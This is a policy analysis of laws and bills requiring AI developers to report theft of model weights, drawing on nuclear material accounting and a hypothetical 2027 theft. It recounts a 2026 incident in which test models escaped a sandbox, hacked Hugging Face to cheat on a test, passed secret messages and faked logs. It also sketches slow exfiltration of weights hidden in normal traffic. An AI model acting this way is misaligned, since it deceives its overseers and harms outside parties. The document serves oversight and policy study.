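Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 300. Its books show 400 kilograms, but staff measure 399.6. The missing 0.4 kilograms may be dust in the pipes or an error in the scales, or someone may have taken it.

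Under the rule, an inventory difference like this does not by itself trigger the one-hour call, presumably because almost every count of loose material produces one. Some sites must instead send the NRC a summary of each count within 45 or 60 days of starting it. Others with more than 350 grams must count at least once every 12 months and keep the results on file. A careful thief could therefore go unnoticed for months at a nuclear site too, because the one-hour deadline applies only once the site knows of a loss, and it may not know until the annual count.

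If someone copies a model's weights, the same calculation gives zero, because the developer has one file on its server both before and after the theft. The extra copy is on a machine that the developer cannot inspect.

Developers can still adapt some parts of material accounting. Nuclear sites must record the location and identity of the material they hold, and a developer could do the same for every copy of its weights, including backups and the versions saved during training. Regular scans would find copies missing from the register, such as one on a researcher's laptop. The scans would show how many places a thief could have taken the weights from, though they would not find the thief's copy.

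When one nuclear site sends material to another, both must file a record, so that comparing the two should reveal a mistake or a lie by either site. Developers and their cloud providers could do the same whenever weights move between them. Access logs would also record who opened the weight files and when, and therefore who had the opportunity to copy them. Intruders often try to erase such logs, so the logs should be stored out of their reach. The nuclear rules likewise require sites to protect their records against tampering.

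The closest substitute for weighing uranium is to measure the data that leaves the system:

unexplained outflow = all data sent out − approved transfers and normal traffic

How well traffic monitoring detects theft depends on where the weights are. If a two-terabyte model is on a system that normally sends out 100 terabytes a day, a thief could remove 20 gigabytes a day and have the whole model in 100 days while adding only 0.02 percent to the traffic. On an isolated system that normally sends out 50 gigabytes a day, the same theft would raise traffic by 40 percent, which is much harder to miss. A rule that required traffic records but not isolation might therefore give very little warning of theft, even if it produced a lot of data.

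A nuclear site's next measurement of its uranium may reveal a theft even if the cameras failed and the guards saw nothing. Copying model weights leaves the originals unchanged, so if a developer's logs fail during a theft, checking the weights later will not reveal it.

Some nuclear sites must report when theft has become possible, even if nothing is missing. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Special reports* applies to certain sites covered by the US agreement with the IAEA. It requires a site to telephone the NRC immediately if its containment changes unexpectedly and "unauthorized removal of nuclear material has become possible". A comparable duty for AI would cover a developer that found its weights had been exposed to the internet for a week with no record of who had accessed them. This is probably the nuclear rule most worth adopting, because a developer can often tell that its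 weights were exposed even when it cannot tell whether anyone took them.

The requirement to report recovered nuclear material has no useful counterpart for model weights. Nuclear companies must tell the NRC when they find a lost shipment, and they can end the search once they have accounted for all the material. Police who found a stolen model on a thief's computer would know the location of one copy but could not rule out others.

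## What laws and pending bills require of AI developers

California was the first US state to make frontier developers report safety incidents, but its law covers the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The European Union has a voluntary code under which AI companies report such a theft within five days, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Two bills in the US Congress would require a report within 72 hours or seven days, but neither had become law by the start of December 2026.

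A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, security staff at an AI company discover that an intruder copied the complete weights of its best model to an outside server over the weekend. The company trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, earns several billion dollars a year, has offices in California and New York, and sells the model in Europe. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the copy and nobody has been harmed.

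A related US rule, set by executive order in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held their weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A theft of weights that has caused no harm fits none of these categories, so the developer does not have to report it to California under this law.

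Suppose that in June someone uses the stolen model to sabotage a factory and injures a worker. The company must now report the theft to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. But it has no logs of what the thief does with the copy, so it may never find out that the theft has become reportable.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

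New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before the imagined theft. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Amendments in March 2026 brought the law much closer to California's, so it probably doesn't cover a harmless theft either. Developers must report covered incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

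Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have given large developers 15 days to report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the state Senate.

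### The European Union's act and its code

The EU's AI Act applies to the company because it sells its model in Europe. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold.

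However, the Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act alone probably does not require a report, because on the Monday the theft has led to none of these. A lawyer could argue that losing exclusive control of such an expensive model is serious harm to property. But the company still has its model, and the definition concerns incidents and malfunctions of an AI system, while the fault here was in the company's storage.

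The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, goes further. Measure 9.3 of its Safety and Security chapter gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it names the exfiltration of weights as an example. The five days start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the report would be due on Saturday 6 February. The measure's other deadlines range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

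The Code therefore sets a deadline for reporting weight theft, which the Act may not count as a serious incident. A signatory could argue that the deadline applies only if the theft meets the Act's definition. The more natural reading is that the company should report the theft regardless, since the drafters would otherwise have had little reason to name exfiltration.

The Code also requires more information than California does. Reports should cover the model involved, the chain of events, any harm, the company's response and, eventually, the root cause. Signatories update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is hard to say when a weight theft is resolved, because a company might reasonably consider it resolved once it had shut the intruder out, even if the stolen copy was still in use.

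OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show another way that it complies with the Act. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They apply to violations of the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that did not report a harmless theft might violate the Code without clearly breaking the law.

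### General rules on cyberattacks

General laws on cyberattacks may also cover model theft. The most relevant in the United States is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. This requirement does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for completing it.

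Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though AI development is not. The proposed rule would cover companies in any of these sectors that exceed the government's small-business size limits, so the imagined developer would very probably qualify. Companies would have to report a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in their systems, and the theft of a developer's most valuable files should meet that test even if no one were hurt. CIRCIA sets no fixed fine for failing to report, but CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

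Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. They must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, they have four business days from that decision to disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the imagined company is listed and its lawyers decide on the Monday that the theft is material, the filing is due on Friday 5 February.

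An SEC filing is public. It describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but the company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety. Because the rule was made for shareholders, its test is a poor measure of public danger. A very large company could decide that the loss of an older model would not affect its profits, even if that model could help someone build a weapon.

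China has the shortest deadline. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of networks in China must report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. If they don't yet know the cause, they can report the basic facts first and the rest later. One test of severity is a direct economic loss of more than 5 million yuan, which is hard to apply when the owner still has a copy of what was stolen. A leak that threatens national security can also qualify. The measures would not apply to the imagined company unless it ran networks in China, but they could apply to a Chinese developer whose weights were stolen.

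### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would clearly cover the imagined theft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its definition of a critical safety incident begins almost identically to California's, with unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but omits California's condition about death or bodily injury.

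Under this wording, a company would have to report an intruder's access to the weight files even if the intruder copied nothing. The bill also defines a "model weight" as a single numerical parameter, so if a thief took the model in small daily portions, the first portion would trigger the duty to report. The company would not need to work out whether the thief had enough of the model to run it.

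The reporting duty, which covers theft, applies to every company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. Several of the bill's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework and paying for an annual audit, apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million.

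The company would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. If clear logs established this at nine on Monday morning, the report would be due by nine on Thursday morning. The report would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. As in California, if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to notify a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

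The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is weakest in what it requires a report to contain. The Act itself requires only the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it is associated with the company's internal use of a model. A company could meet these requirements without identifying which version of the model was stolen, how the intruder got in, or how well the model performs at hacking or biology. The Under Secretary can require more by regulation and would need to, because officials cannot judge the danger without knowing what the stolen model can do.

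The bill lets companies amend a report "as necessary" but sets no deadline for a fuller one. Nuclear sites must file their fuller report within 60 days. The Pentagon's experience suggests that companies will file few updates if the decision is left to them.

The bill would also set up a confidential channel for members of the public to report the theft. An employee or outside researcher could use it if the company did not report the theft itself. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public.

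An incident report would describe how an attacker got into a company that may still have the same flaw, so it is important to keep the report secret. The FRONTIER Act limits access within the government to staff with a specific need to know. It also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, which could put copies in dozens of offices with varying security. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, but that exemption covers only the part of the bill on assessments. Incident reports would have to rely on the general exemptions in existing law, such as the one for trade secrets, unless Congress added a sentence to the bill exempting them too.

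A company that fails to report could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Failing to report for 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, a minor sum for a company that earns billions but not for a small developer. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who has opted in could sue for the penalty. Congress would receive anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2028. A separate part of the bill allows emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk.

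### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has written a narrower bill that covers only reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), whose text dates from June, would give developers seven days to report an event once they know or reasonably believe that a reportable one has occurred. The imagined company would have until Monday 8 February.

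The Secretary of Commerce, who would receive the reports, could set a deadline shorter than the seven-day maximum, and would have to require faster reports of events that present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A capable model stolen by unknown people could easily count as an ongoing risk. If the Secretary took that view, the deadline for most weight thefts might be much shorter than a week.

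The list of reportable events is longer than in the FRONTIER Act. It includes:

- unauthorized access to weights and their theft
- an attempted theft that the developer reasonably thinks had a credible prospect of success
- evidence that someone has exfiltrated or materially compromised the weights
- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy its own weights out of the company, outside a test environment
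- a serious event that was reasonably likely and failed to happen only by luck or for other reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards

The list also covers dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to accelerate cyberattacks or weapons development. A company would therefore report to Commerce on what its models can do even if nobody had attacked it. If a model were later stolen, these reports would help officials assess the theft because the officials would already know something about the model.

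Moran's definition of weights is narrower than Obernolte and Trahan's. It covers the parameters or other internal files that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". A tenth of the files might not meet this definition, so a company that lost only that much could argue that it didn't have to report the theft. It would probably still have to report an attempted theft, or access to the full set.

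The AI Incident Reporting Act requires more useful information. A report must give the date of discovery and describe the event, any known or suspected attacker, method of attack, vulnerability or failed safeguard, and the implications for national security or public safety. The developer need only include these facts "to the extent known", so it can send the first notice before it finishes investigating. It must then file supplemental reports as it learns more and describe its steps to reduce the risk. The bill would be better if it also set a deadline for the first supplemental report.

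Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill leaves Commerce to decide which companies it covers. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set the thresholds, which could be based on a model's abilities as well as its size. Thresholds based on abilities could cover a dangerous model trained with relatively little computing power. However, the duty would not apply to any company until Commerce set the thresholds, and a future administration could keep the number of covered companies small.

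Commerce could impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, after a hearing. It would also have investigative powers, including demanding records and compelling witnesses to testify, which would help it find out whether a company that reported a theft on 8 February had learned of it in January. Under the FRONTIER Act's reporting section, the government would instead have to take the company to court.

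The reports would be exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, and the bill restricts their use against the company that filed them. Commerce could still share them with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

### The kill switch bill

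Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to stop their systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

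The bill probably would not help with the imagined theft. It focuses on systems that a company runs and can therefore stop, but a developer cannot shut down a thief's copy. It is also unclear whether weight theft is a covered incident. The bill covers only systems that are offered to third parties, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The theft of an unreleased model would therefore not be covered, even if the model was the company's most capable.

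The same limits might exclude the breach at Hugging Face that prompted the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

### Whether federal law would replace state law

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The incidents named in the bill include unauthorized access to model weights and their exfiltration. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

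The sponsors meant the clause to displace existing state laws, although the word "new" could suggest that those laws would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

The federal bill would require developers to report weight theft even when it causes no harm, which California does not. Engineers dealing with an intrusion would also file a single federal report instead of several state reports with different deadlines and forms. The main drawback would be that states could not later adopt stricter rules. For example, a legislature could not respond to a serious theft by requiring reports within 24 hours or more information about the stolen model.

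The clause also has two gaps. First, the federal duty covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules protects any company that builds an AI model. A developer just below the threshold would have no federal duty to report a theft, and states could not impose one. This gap could grow, because the Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it. Second, the ban would take effect on enactment, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel. During that time, companies could have no state duties and no working federal one.

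Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, so a state could keep or adopt a 24-hour deadline. California's reporting rule would be harder to classify, because SB 53 is weaker than the bill on weight theft and may be stronger elsewhere. Courts would need to know whether to compare whole laws or individual duties, and the full text of the revision was not public by the end of November.

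States also face pressure from the White House. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that withholds some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and assigns a Justice Department team to challenge state AI rules, according to the same Broadband Breakfast article. Congress has been less willing to block the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft released by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing it.

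### Where the bills stand

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that he thought the House could combine it with 11 related bills and vote in December. Several of those 11 bills had cleared a committee by September, but none had reached the House floor.

After Democrats won the House and Senate in the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties for companies whose AI systems help to build new models. The expansion could change what triggers a report, when it is due or what it must contain, so the July text is only a guide to what Congress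 might eventually pass.

Lieu wants a vote on the kill switch bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu's position grew stronger in November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee late that month. Moran now co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety that plans to write and advance AI bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

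The new Congress will be more interested in AI safety, but President Trump can still veto its bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create some openings, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A federal duty to report weight theft is therefore unlikely to be operating by the date of the imagined case. Even if Congress passed either reporting bill in January 2027, Commerce would have until July to set up the channel or choose the companies.

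### The imagined theft under each rule

The table's entries for the bills show what would apply if Congress passed the text described above and the agencies finished their rules. Where the theft itself would not require a report, the deadline listed is for incidents that would.

| Rule and status | Report due for a theft without harm? | Deadline | Recipient | Main contents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
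| California SB 53, in force | No | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if there is imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
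| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Probably not | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant facts and possible corrective measures | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes, for signatories | 5 days (Saturday 6 February) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Model, events, harm, response; later the root cause | No separate fine |
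| CIRCIA, once its final rule takes effect | Probably | 72 hours (Thursday 4 February) | CISA | Systems affected, method of attack, effects | No fixed fine; subpoena and court action |
| SEC Form 8-K, in force | Only if the company is listed and the theft is material | 4 business days after deciding it is material | The public, through the SEC | Nature, scope, timing, effect on the business | SEC enforcement action |
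| China's incident measures, in force | Only for networks in China, if serious enough | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace authority; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | Basic facts first, then cause and response | Penalties under other Chinese laws |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Yes | 72 hours (Thursday 4 February) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Date, why it qualifies, any link to internal use | $1 million per violation per day |
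| AI Incident Reporting Act, bill | Yes, if Commerce has designated the model | 7 days (Monday 8 February) or less | Secretary of Commerce | Event, discovery date, suspected attacker, method, failed safeguards, implications | $2 million per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Unclear | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Unclear | $2 million per day; $20 million for defying an emergency order |

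## Which events should trigger a report

Some rules would require a developer to report the theft imagined for February 2027 and others would not, because legislators have made different choices about which events trigger a report, how certain the developer must be that one happened, and which models the duty covers.

A developer with poor logs may be unable to tell whether an intruder copied the weights. If the law requires a report only when weights are copied, the developer could wait for evidence that may not exist. A law that covers any unauthorized access to the weights avoids this problem. Legislators can therefore get earlier reports either by naming an earlier event or by accepting weaker evidence of a later one. Naming an earlier event is usually simpler to apply, because engineers can check whether an account opened a file, while lawyers can dispute what a reasonable person would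 have believed.

### Whether someone must be hurt first

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make the main case against requiring reports only for events that have caused harm. AI companies understand their technology and its risks much better than governments do, and reports are supposed to narrow that gap. Often nobody can tell whether an event has made the public less safe without details that only the company has. "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information," they write, so a law should not require the company to establish the risk before it reports. They add that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous damage, the government will learn little new. They would make model theft reportable even if it has harmed nobody.

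Their argument covers AI incidents in general, but it is stronger for weight theft than for most. A company whose own product injures someone may hear about it from the victim. A developer has no such link to the people harmed by a stolen model, so it may never learn that its duty to report has begun.

A harm requirement has some advantages, because injuries are easier to recognise than risks and the requirement keeps a state office out of a company's routine security problems. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, but a law can exclude routine incidents without requiring an injury by naming the few that matter, as the nuclear rules do for stolen plutonium.

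The burden on companies also depends on what a report must contain. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of events and more demanding reports for a narrower range. California requires little more than a date, a reason and a short description, which a developer could easily supply for a theft that has hurt nobody.

### The case for narrow definitions

The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions that companies can apply consistently, tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm and written with advice from the companies that will have to report. It worries about vague wording as well as about too many reports. If each company interprets an open-ended definition differently, officials cannot compare the results, because a company that reports ten incidents may only have read the definition more cautiously than one that reports none. The airlines and IT firms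 that worked for TRANSCOM had this problem with a single contract clause.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants to protect voluntary sharing. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with concrete security improvements at member companies. If telling a competitor about a failed intrusion could create a duty to tell the government, a company's lawyers might advise it to tell neither. A law can reduce this risk by basing the duty only on what a developer knows about its own systems, whether or not it has discussed the matter with other companies. It cannot remove the risk entirely, because a competitor's warning may lead a developer to find an intruder it then has to report.

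A reporting trigger can be precise without requiring that anyone was harmed. "Someone copied the weights without permission" is precise and doesn't mention harm, while "loss of control" is vague even if a law also requires an injury. Arnold and Llerena partly agree, since they also criticise laws that depend on proving deception or loss of control. But one of their own suggested triggers is "unexpected" information, and two companies could easily disagree about what they had expected. They would let a regulator refine the list of triggers and drop types of event once people understand them well. Weight theft is already specific enough to go into the statute itself.

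### The Hugging Face breach under existing law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off some safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

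The breach is a useful test of the state laws, even though it was not a theft of weights, because it was serious, affected an outside company and injured nobody.

California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. The list below follows Counsel Stack's copy of California's law.

- Weight theft did not apply. Even if the models had copied themselves to an outside server, this category would not have covered it until someone was hurt.
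- Harm from a catastrophic risk means an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach came nowhere near this.
- Loss of control arguably happened, but it too counts only if someone is killed or injured.
- Deception does not require any harm, so it was the only category that might have applied.

An event falls into the deception category only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

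When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR published an independent investigation, which found that the AI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks a lot like deception, and it is the best public evidence that the first condition applied, but it came weeks after a report would have been due. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the breach by 21 July, so a 15-day deadline would have passed by 5 August at the latest.

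Commentators disagree about the second condition. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking on a set task and, as far as they knew, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the law's wording better, because the law excludes an evaluation designed to elicit the deception in question, and a hacking test is not necessarily designed to do that.

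The third condition is the hardest to meet. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so a lawyer could argue that the breach showed such a risk had grown. But the risk must be of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and these models broke into a company to cheat on a test. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was too far removed from that kind of disaster to clearly meet the condition.

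California officials decided that the breach was not reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a lawmaker asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". He acknowledged that the state knew about the recent incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

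The two reporting bills in Congress would probably have covered the breach. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury, although the House bill text does not define the phrase. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers a model that circumvents safeguards or tries to access systems without authorization. It exempts behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act there. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the California hearing that the conditions behind the breach were not representative of normal deployment. A lawyer could use this point to claim the exemption, but would also have to show that the test was designed to elicit the behaviour, which would be difficult.

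In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past an outside company's security and compromise that company's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because they belong to the developer rather than an outside company. California would need a separate amendment to cover weight theft, and the simplest would be to delete the words about death and bodily injury from the first category.

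### How sure the developer must be

A law could require a report when a developer suspects a theft, reasonably believes that one has happened, or has confirmed it. The Pentagon's clause is close to the suspicion standard, since it covers cases in which someone "may" have copied information. Both federal bills use reasonable belief. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. The FRONTIER Act's wording is better because it depends on the facts the company had. The other wording gives a slow company more room to argue that its staff had the facts but had not yet reached a conclusion.

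Suppose a developer's logs show that an engineer's account opened the weight files from an unknown computer at 3 a.m. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the engineer travelling. But if the same system also sent out two terabytes of encrypted data that night, and nobody at the company can explain the transfer, a reasonable person would believe that someone had stolen the model. A regulator could publish examples like this and presume a reasonable belief whenever the facts match one of them, so that engineers would not need a legal opinion during an intrusion.

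A developer may need evidence from outside the company to confirm a theft. If a thief posts the model online or sends a sample with a ransom demand, the developer can compare those weights with its own. A spy who keeps the model secret will not provide that evidence, so a rule limited to confirmed thefts would tend to miss the most capable thieves.

The standard of certainty also determines how many reports officials receive. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off and do not estimate how often theft occurs. Suppose that five developers together have 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which two are thefts. A reasonable-belief test catches 95 percent of the thefts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other events:

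reports = (0.95 × 2) + (0.05 × 998) = 1.9 + 49.9 ≈ 52

If companies reported only confirmed thefts, and could confirm half of them, there would be one report a year.

| Standard | Reports a year | Thefts reported | Thefts missed | Reports for each theft reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any suspicion | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 500 |
| Reasonable belief | About 52 | 1.9 on average | 0.1 on average | About 27 |
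| Confirmed theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an official needed two working days to examine each report, 1,000 reports would occupy about nine people full-time for a year, while 52 would take about half of one person's time. A missed theft could matter far more than a few months of an official's work, so 27 reports for each real theft may be justified.

The number of reports depends mostly on how often developers wrongly flag innocent events. If they flagged 20 percent of those events instead of 5 percent, officials would get about 200 reports. If the test caught only 60 percent of thefts, officials would still get about 51 reports and would have little sign that thefts were being missed. The calculation also leaves out any theft that never looked suspicious.

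### Which models the duty should cover

The computing threshold in most US laws and bills is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before any incident occurs. But it is an imperfect guide to danger, since a smaller model trained with better methods may be more capable than an older, larger one. At the California hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model and asked whether the threshold should be lower, according to CalMatters.

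A computing threshold also creates a problem with unfinished models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, but a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If someone stole a version saved at 80 percent of that amount, the company could argue that the stolen file was not yet a frontier model. That version might already be very capable, and a thief with enough computers could continue training it.

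The AI Incident Reporting Act allows a threshold based on what models can do. Such a threshold measures danger more directly than one based on computing power, but it requires testing, and thieves may take a new model before anyone has tested it. The two approaches work best together, with the regulator using computing power to decide whether a developer must report at all and capability to decide how urgently. The regulator could also add smaller models by name if tests show that they are dangerous, and treat an untested model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise.

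### Seven hard cases

If an intruder steals an engineer's password and gets past every defence but the last, neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act clearly covers the incident unless the intruder reached the weights. The House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act covers an attempted theft that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect" of success. A company that has just stopped an attack will be tempted to conclude that the attack never had much chance. A more objective rule would require a report whenever only one independent barrier remained between the attacker and the weights. Companies with few barriers would have to report more often, which would give them a reason to add barriers.

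In another case, an outsider's account opens the weight files, but the traffic records for that night are missing, so the developer may not be able to tell whether the files were copied. The FRONTIER Act sensibly covers the access itself, but it would also cover an employee who opened the wrong folder out of curiosity. A law could exempt access by a developer's own staff if the logs show that nothing was copied. If the logs cannot show this, the developer should report the access. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting by keeping poor records.

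The two federal bills differ on whether a developer must report the theft of part of a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act is right to include partial theft. A thief who takes a tenth of the files usually cannot run the model, but has found a way to get data out and may take the rest. The size of the transfer is also a poor guide to whether the thief has a working model, because storing each number less precisely can make a working copy of the whole model much smaller.

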